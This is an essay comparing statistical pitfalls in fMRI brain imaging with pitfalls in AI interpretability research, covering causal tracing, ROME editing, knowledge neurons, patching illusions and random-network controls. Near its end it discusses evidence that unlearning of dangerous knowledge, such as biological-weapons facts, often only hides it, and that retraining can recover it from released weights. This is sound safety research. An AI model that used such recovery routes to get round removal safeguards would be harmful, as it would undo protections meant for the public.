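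A scanner takes a reading from every voxel in the brain every two or three seconds. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) describes how software then smooths the readings by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, and usually fits each person's brain to a standard one. The software then tests each voxel separately for a difference in signal between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the tasks had no effect on that voxel. The researcher picks a threshold, perhaps p < 0.001, and the software colours the voxels that pass.

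The difficulty is the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. If none of them responded to the task, a threshold of 0.05 would still let through about 6,500, and a threshold of 0.001 would let through about 130. For $m$ independent tests at threshold $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^m$$

With a significance threshold $\alpha$ of 0.001, the chance of at least one false positive is 10 percent for 100 independent tests, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99.9 percent for 10,000. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

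The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the whole brain (the family-wise error rate) at 5 percent, each of 130,000 voxels would need a p-value below about 0.0000004. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so the tests are not independent. Researchers therefore use corrections that account for how smooth the data are, or they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass.

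### The salmon

By 2009 every major software package offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. To show what could happen without them, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, the salmon had come from a fish market about an hour earlier.

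In the version of the experiment published as a full paper in 2010, Bennett and colleagues showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The photographs came in 12 blocks of ten seconds, with 12 seconds of rest after each. The researchers then compared the readings during the photographs with those during rest, as they would have for a human volunteer.

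The researchers used a threshold of p < 0.001 and ignored any cluster of fewer than three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels they searched passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. The paper also describes a smaller patch in the spinal column. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, but smoothing makes false positives cluster, so the total varies a lot from scan to scan and 16 is not unusual. When they corrected for multiple comparisons, no voxels passed, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent.

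Researchers were using uncorrected thresholds like this one in real studies. Bennett and colleagues found that 26 percent of the relevant 2008 papers in *NeuroImage* and 40 percent in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* had not corrected for multiple comparisons. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 presenters hadn't. We can't estimate from the salmon scan how many of those results were false, because that also depends on how often real effects occur in people. The scan does show that a neat patch of apparent activity in an anatomically plausible place is not, by itself, evidence that anything happened there. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* reports that a few bloggers took the scan to mean the fish was thinking. AI researchers later ran a check similar to the salmon scan by looking for meaningful features in networks with random weights.

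### What a patch leaves out

Even a patch that survives correction is easy to misread. The salmon study's threshold corresponded to a test score of 3.15, so a voxel scoring 3.2 would be red and its neighbour at 3.1 grey, though the two had responded almost identically. The threshold creates the patch's sharp edge, and grey areas may contain plenty of activity that was slightly too weak or variable to pass. The colours usually represent the strength of the statistical evidence, which depends on noise and sample size as well as on how much the signal changed.

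The comparison condition matters just as much. Vul and colleagues note that any task engages most of the brain, which is why researchers subtract activity during one task from activity during another. A region that is equally active in both does not appear on the map, but it may appear with a different comparison.

A group map also averages over people, some of whom may show nothing at that spot. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes a language study in which 13 brain regions differed between men and women. When the researchers shuffled the volunteers into random mixed-sex groups, they found 14 regions that differed. The maps are also coarse. A voxel, the smallest dot on a map, contains around 5.5 million neurons by one estimate, and some of them inhibit others.

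### Circular selection

Vul and colleagues began with a puzzle about correlations. Studies of personality and emotion were reporting that activity in some small region tracked people's questionnaire scores almost perfectly. One of them, by Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague, had put 13 people through a game designed to make them feel rejected, and reported a correlation of 0.88 between their distress and activity in the anterior cingulate. (Two of its authors later made the disputed claim that part of this region is selective for pain.)

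Such figures looked too high to be possible. Noise in either measurement weakens the correlation that researchers observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated. The reliability of personality scales rarely exceeds 0.8 and that of fMRI readings rarely exceeds 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a measured correlation of only about 0.75 on average.

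Vul and colleagues asked how the correlations in 55 papers had been calculated, and got details for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated questionnaire scores with activity in every voxel, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and then reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data, which is circular analysis. When applied to ten simulated subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this procedure produced very high correlations and a convincing scatter plot. With only ten subjects, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.7 to pass the threshold, so any correlation that passes will look impressive.

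They also offered readers, for $50, a list of stocks whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island. They had searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and averaged the ones with the strongest correlations.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing voxels with one half of the data and measuring the correlation in the other half, or by choosing the region beforehand based on anatomy. The problem was common well outside personality research. Science News reports that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found some form of circularity in 42 percent of the fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

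Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, called the argument overstated and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate results. They thought the argument cast suspicion on sound methods for deciding whether an effect exists. It is fair to separate that question from how large the effect is, because if researchers correct properly when they select voxels, circularity exaggerates the size of a correlation but does not create it. Vul and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that the corrections in many of these papers had worked.

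### A fault in the correction itself

Seven years later, Nichols helped show that one widely used correction often failed. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) analyzed scans of resting healthy people as if they had been doing tasks, in 3 million group analyses. No one had done a task, so every "activation" was false. A correction set to 5 percent should have let through at least one false patch in 5 percent of analyses.

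For tests on single voxels, the three main software packages met the 5 percent standard and were if anything too strict. Cluster inference was less reliable. In this method, researchers set a fairly lenient first threshold and then test whether the patches that pass it are larger than chance would produce. With a first threshold of p = 0.01, the error rate was at least 50 percent and reached 70 percent in the worst cases. With p = 0.001, it was much closer to 5 percent, though usually still above it. The software assumed that the similarity between voxels fades quickly with distance, along a bell-shaped curve. In real brains it fades more slowly, so large patches arise by chance more often than the software allowed for. Permutation tests, which shuffle the data many times to see how large chance patches get, mostly gave the right error rate.

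An earlier version of the work, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), also tested the popular rule of thumb of accepting any patch of at least ten voxels at p < 0.001. With this rule, the chance of at least one false patch was between 50 and 90 percent for nearly all the software functions tested.

*Cluster failure* also overclaimed when it said that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", a sentence that Gelman (2016) quoted in *fMRI clusterf* and that newspapers repeated. Forty thousand was roughly the size of the entire fMRI literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols regretted the number and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting. The journal first refused a correction because it changed an interpretation and not a fact, but later published one. A 2018 follow-up,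 *Cluster failure revisited*, put the figure at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies. Nichols also calculated that some 13,000 papers had used no correction for multiple comparisons, which is arguably worse.

Many readers misunderstood the 70 percent as well. It was the chance of at least one false patch, not the share of patches that were false, as Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) explained. A study could have twenty real patches and one false one. Flandin and Friston's *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) argued that the method fails only with a lenient first threshold, and that specialists already knew this. That may be true, but by Nichols's estimate about a quarter of the papers using corrected cluster inference had used one.

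### Seventy teams and fifty thousand people

Software errors aside, an fMRI analysis involves dozens of defensible choices. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team had to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a particular region tracked the size of a potential gain. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

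The share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 percent to 84 percent, depending on the hypothesis. The teams largely agreed about the hypotheses at either end of that range, but on the other five, between a fifth and two-fifths said yes. A reader of only one team's paper could not have known that a sizeable minority, or a majority, had reached the opposite answer.

Yet many teams that disagreed had similar maps before they applied a threshold, and pooling the maps revealed consistent activation. So the data contained a shared signal, and much of the disagreement arose when teams turned it into a yes or a no. *The Failure of Blobology* (2022) adds that forcing a yes-or-no answer caused some of the divergence. Agreement can be higher in other studies. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports that at least 80 percent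 of 38 teams agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses when analyzing data from a method that measures blood oxygen with light.

Critics next turned to sample size. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data on about 50,000 people to study how differences in people's brains relate to differences in their cognitive ability or mental health. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16. A typical imaging study has about 25 participants. At that size, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two honest teams can find opposite relationships. With fewer than 500 people, results replicated about 5 percent of the time.

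Marek and colleagues also found that correcting for multiple comparisons makes replication *less* likely in small studies of this kind. When true correlations are tiny, only estimates greatly inflated by chance can pass a strict threshold, and these shrink when the study is repeated. Correction reduces false positives, but it can't make up for the limited information in a sample of 25.

Not every brain scan study needs thousands of volunteers. Marek and colleagues exempt studies of brain damage, interventions and changes within the same person, where effects are larger. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that even for differences between people, 75 to 500 participants were enough for five of the six traits they tested. They combined signals from across the brain and measured accuracy only on people whose data had not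 been used to train the model. Their data were unusually good, and they warned against generalizing too far. Their method also gives up some localization, because a prediction that draws on the whole brain doesn't point to one region.

### What neuroscientists changed

The three main software packages now all support permutation tests. Researchers have built much larger shared datasets, and more researchers register their hypotheses in advance. Nichols pressed journals to require full maps without thresholds, so that others could see effects just below the cut-off and pool results across studies. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended analysing the same data in several ways and reporting all the results.

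The salmon study probably helped make researchers take statistical correction more seriously. It won an Ig Nobel prize in 2012, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about correction. But progress was slow. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) cites an earlier count in which 41 percent of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Some neuroscientists also worried about overcorrecting, since a threshold strict enough to eliminate every false positive will miss real but modest effects.

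Statistical reform leaves the problem of reverse inference untouched. A perfectly corrected patch in the insula is still poor evidence of love.

### Whether the pictures persuade

Many critics of brain imaging believed that the pictures themselves made people gullible. The main evidence came from *Seeing is believing* (2008), in which David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles about brain research, some with faulty reasoning. One article argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing math both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning as sounder when an article came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture. In another experiment, a brain image made readers more likely to agree with a news article claiming that scans could detect criminals.

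The same year, Deena Weisberg and colleagues published *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, which people often cite alongside it. Participants read, without pictures, about a psychological finding, such as people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know, followed by either a good explanation or a circular one that only restated the finding. Some versions added that brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobes, which explained nothing further. Non-experts and students taking a neuroscience course found the circular explanations considerably more satisfying with the neuroscience added, but experts did not.

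The finding about pictures has mostly failed to hold up. Robert Michael and colleagues, in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), repeated the news article experiment ten times with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, the image had little or no effect. Martha Farah and Cayce Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* (2013), added that the original comparison wasn't quite fair. A brain image shows where the activity was, which a bar graph doesn't, so readers might reasonably give it some weight. They suspected that the idea had spread because it was appealing. Farah, the neuroscientist who had compared the swing voters' scans to tea leaves, was herself a critic of careless imaging.

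The effect of neuroscience wording has held up better than the effect of brain images. In *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations more convincing, and that adding brain images to the text made no further difference. In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. People tend to prefer explanations that mention a more basic science, even when the extra information is irrelevant.

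The people giving these ratings had nothing at stake. The study closest to the Semrau case is *The influence of fMRI lie detection evidence on juror decision-making* (McCabe, Castel and Matthew Rhodes, 2011). Mock jurors convicted more often when the evidence that a defendant was lying came from fMRI than when it came from a polygraph. The difference vanished when a cross-examination questioned the technique's validity. This supports the Tennessee judge's worry about juries, but suggests that a well-informed opponent can do a lot to correct the problem.

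### Displays that explain AI models

AI researchers have run similar experiments with software that explains a model's predictions. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that chart how much each input contributed to a prediction, then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a spurious jump in predicted income at that age. Many participants trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some invented reasons why odd patterns made sense. The participants built such models for a living, so their technical training protected them less than expertise had in Weisberg's study, where the experts knew the subject of the explanations.

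Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a simple model. Some saw the model's internal weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of a small model were better at predicting its outputs, but people who saw weights were worse at noticing the model's large errors. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

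In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, although people relied less on the incorrect ones when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

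Explanations can help if they are easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed route reduced overreliance, because a person could see at a glance whether the route ran through a wall.

None of these experiments tested feature labels or other displays from mechanistic interpretability, so how far they apply is partly a guess. But a label such as "deception" is much more like Weisberg's sentence about the frontal lobes than like a highlighted route. It attributes behaviour to something more basic inside the system, and most readers cannot check it.

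## Where a language model stores a fact

Researchers can intervene on a language model's activity, so localization claims about AI can have stronger evidence than most brain scans provide. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the source of one of the best-known claims, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked "Where does a large language model store its facts?" and answered that it stores them in the middle layers.

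### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers "Seattle". To find out which internal activity this answer depends on, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they gave the model the sentence and recorded all its activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model usually got the answer wrong.
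3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but reset the activity at one layer and one token to its value in the clean run, and let the rest of the calculation proceed.

If the model answers "Seattle" again in the third run, the restored activity carries enough information about the Space Needle to recover the fact. Meng and colleagues repeated this for every layer and token. They called the method causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. The effect of a piece of activity is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

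Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activity in the final layers at the end of the sentence also helped a lot. That was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding.

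Besides attention heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. At the earlier site, restoring MLP activity recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in later layers then copies this output to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

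### Editing the fact

Tracing deals with activity, which lasts only for one run. A model's lasting memory is in its weights. To test whether the facts were in the weights of the middle MLPs, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, $W$, as a lookup table. A "key" $k_*$ is the activity that the subject's name produces inside the MLP, and a "value" $v_*$ is an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix to

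$$\hat{W}=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}\quad\text{so that}\quad \hat{W}k_*=v_*$$

Here $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the output the researcher wants and the MLP's current output. $C$ describes the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it limits the damage to other facts.

In GPT-2 XL, the method made the new answer more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96 percent of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not change how the model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after.

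Edits carried over to new wordings best when they were made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which matched the location found by the average trace. Meng and colleagues wrote that this suggested an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". Elsewhere they used more cautious words, such as "hypothesize" and "posit". The edits showed that changing these weights is enough to change the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there.

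*But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post, calls the ROME paper one of the most influential in its part of the AI alignment community. It summarizes the paper's main finding by saying that facts like "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" seem to be stored in the early-middle MLPs. It also says that many people were surprised to hear about ROME's limitations.

### Whether the trace predicts where an edit works

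If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer the trace identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this for each fact individually, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already got right. They traced each fact, then tried to overwrite it with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. Two scores went into the comparison:

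$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}}\qquad \text{edit success}=\frac{q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}}}{1-q_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true answer and $q$ is the probability of the false answer that the edit is meant to insert. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 percent to 0.1 percent. A layer that restored it to 92.3 percent would have a tracing effect of 1.

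For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor, MEMIT, normally edit in this model (layers 4 to 9). Editing within that range still worked on those facts. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the tracing effect was stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

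Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Someone who already knew which layer the researchers had edited would therefore learn almost nothing more from the trace.

ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7 percent explained by the choice of layer probably just reflects failed edits to the last layer. Success varied little across the other layers, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second model, a second set of facts and other editing methods, so a ceiling on ROME's scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

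They also tried changing the task, since location might matter more for erasing a fact, or for strengthening one the model already knows, than for replacing one. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation on any of these tasks. It did best when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task with little practical use that they had designed to resemble tracing. Even then, ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

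### Why both findings can be true

Tracing identifies activity that carries information about a fact, and editing identifies weights that can change the answer. Neither is enough to show where the fact is stored, because that information can pass through several parts of the model before it reaches the output, and an edit to any of them could change the answer, even in a part that does not store the fact.

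Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", but leave it as a hypothesis. It fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. If they are, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show whether layer 6 held the original fact.

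Tracing was still informative. It highlighted the last token of the subject's name, and edits aimed at that token work better on average than edits aimed at others.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) had already made a more precise claim, reporting a way to find the neurons that express a particular fact, typically two to five of them. The method measures how strongly the probability of the right answer depends on each neuron, then keeps the neurons that score highly across different wordings of the fact. Silencing these neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The experiments used only fill-in-the-blank sentences, a limitation stated in the paper.

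Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. English speakers say "those horses" but not "that horses", and the search found one neuron in BERT for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared for every pair of words involving "these" or "those". By the standards of the original work, grammar was about as localized as facts, and in the same layers.

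Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" appears more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar. Silencing such neurons also rarely changed the outcome, reversing the model's choice in at most 5.2 percent of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the neuron-editing method succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and the facts.

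Niu and colleagues also tested ROME. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with Ottawa. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that a reversed statement needs its own edit. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

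How far to accept this depends on how strictly one defines knowledge. Whatever the definition, a model that has stopped recommending a dentist for "toothache" but still recommends one for "tooth pain" has not lost the fact.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Researchers can patch a single direction in a layer's activity, rather than all of it, and use training to search for a direction that changes the model's answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer at a place the model does not normally use.

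They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input to its output through three units. Unit 1 tracks the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always at zero. Unit 3 does the work. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activity from a run where the input was 5, along a direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch divides this difference between the two units:

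| | Weight in output | Input 1 | Input 1, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Output** | | **1** | **5** |

The patch looks completely successful because the output is exactly what an input of 5 would produce, but neither patched unit contributes to the output in an ordinary run. The patch uses the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2.

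Makelov and colleagues found the same thing with facts in GPT-2 XL. Copying one direction of an MLP's activity from another prompt made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. It also disappeared when they copied the MLP's entire activity instead of one direction, which is hard to explain if the MLP held the fact. They also showed that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to patching a single direction, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

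In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the word "illusion". Some of them had developed the direction-finding method that Makelov and colleagues used. They applied the proposed check to unit 3 of the tiny network, which carries the input to the output. Patching in unit 3's value from an input of 5 gives an output of 5, as it should. Removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output lowers the result to 1.8, so the check would reject the correct unit.

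Wu and colleagues also criticized the experiment on facts for training and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction found that way might only return the other sentence's answer, and probably would not work for any other fact.

The reply shows that the check is unreliable by itself, but it does not justify inferring a fact's location from a successful patch. Wu and colleagues themselves write that directions found from a single pair "are not meaningful explanations". The two teams also agreed on one successful case, a task in which GPT-2 had to work out which of two people received a bottle of milk. Both found that patching a direction in the stream of activity between layers controlled the answer in 70 to 75 percent of cases. The equivalent patch in an MLP did so in about 4 percent.

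### Attention heads that matter but do not transfer

Causal tracing restores a model's activity on a sentence to the same sentence. A more demanding test is whether activity from one prompt has the same effect in another. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied this test to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual recall included only for comparison.

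Quirke first looked for heads that seemed to have a clear role. Ablating them damaged performance on one kind of task more than on the others, and probes could identify the task from their activity. Restoring that activity after ablation often repaired most of the damage. In Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, ablating five heads hurt performance on clock-time problems nearly four times as much as on any other kind. Restoring the leading head's activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage. Many researchers would have been willing to call it a head for time arithmetic.

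Quirke then copied the head's activity from a problem about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition problem's answer by 1.21. Copying activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the patch had carried over general context and nothing specific to addition. None of the heads that went through the full test transferred a calculation cleanly.

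Quirke cautions that the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and that other parts of the models may carry what these heads did not. Transferring a known task signal into a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27 to 80 percent, but the method could not override an explicit instruction to do something else. Some of the failures may therefore come from the test itself.

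### What later traces have found

The average pattern that Meng and colleagues reported has held up well. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces it in Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds it in four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In those four models too, the early site is at the last token of the subject, in the early-to-middle layers, and mostly in the MLPs.

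The location of an individual fact is less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city with three wordings and found layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find ... in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are only an illustration, but they show why naming a single layer is risky. Tracing is also less precise than its maps suggest, because researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring MLPs at once.

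Some researchers still treat traces as a guide to storage. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, uses tracing to choose seven adjacent layers to edit and infers "highly localized factual storage". The paper notes that the same weights are also heavily involved in unrelated abilities such as code and mathematics.

### Whether an edit removes dangerous knowledge

A developer who believes that a model's knowledge of, say, biological weapons is stored in one place may also believe that editing that place removes the knowledge, and may release the model on that basis. Researchers call removing knowledge from a trained model "unlearning". It is attractive because retraining a large model without the offending data is expensive.

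Tests suggest that unlearning often fails to remove facts from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that further training on ordinary, harmless text could also restore the knowledge, and concludes that the methods had mostly taught models to withhold answers.

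Some of these methods don't depend on localization, so their failures aren't evidence against it. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the connection between localization and unlearning. According to the summary in *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), it found that successful removal did not depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods had picked out. This could mean that location doesn't matter, or that the methods pick the wrong location. Nobody can tell which is true in an ordinary model, because nobody knows the right location.

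To know where facts were stored, Boglioni and colleagues planted them themselves. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, and restricted the training for each group of people to its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then tested how well three leading unlearning methods concentrated their changes on the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main test, on email addresses, the best method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the correct locations scored 0.915. Models treated with the simple method also leaked the fewest addresses after retraining on other people's details, though one of the existing methods prevented leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers just as well.

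This is the best evidence that localization could help with removal if researchers could do it accurately. But localization may look more useful here than it is, for two reasons. Facts a model learns in ordinary training may be spread much more widely than planted ones. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts come from an extra stage of training, as these did. Factors other than location matter too. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) finds that removal does less harm to other abilities in models whose representations overlap less.

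Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen parameters from the start, so that they know where it is stored. For models trained in the usual way, determined attempts to recover the knowledge give more direct evidence of whether it has been removed. These attempts matter most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to recover the knowledge by retraining the model.

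## Interpretable features in networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds interpretable features in one, finding similar features in a trained network is poor evidence that training produced them. Researchers check for this by running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and comparing the results. This control serves roughly the same purpose as the brain scan of a dead salmon, in which an analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found apparent brain activity.

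Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. In a well-known early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from a trained classifier with maps from one with random weights and from one trained on shuffled labels. Some popular methods gave much the same map each time. An edge detector, which outlines objects without using any classifier, produced similar pictures. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the failures. But the result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and guided backpropagation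 passed those. For language models, comparisons with randomized networks go back to probing studies from 2018 and 2019. Méloux and colleagues recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomized embeddings (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token as it enters a model).

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

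Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. Only some of these copies kept the trained embeddings.

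They also needed a case where the method should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on different layers of each network and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1, wrote a label for each feature based on text that activated it. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. A score of 0.5 means it did no better than guessing, and 1 means it was always right.

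The scores for trained and random networks were close together, and both were far above the scores for the noise inputs, which were near 0.5. This held across model sizes and with a second scoring method. A few of the features that Heap and colleagues print for the largest model give an idea of what was scoring well:

| Network | Layer | Label, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | The colour "black" | 0.99 |
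| Trained | 16 | Numbers used as identifiers in formal documents | 0.96 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 16 | The word "record" | 0.97 |
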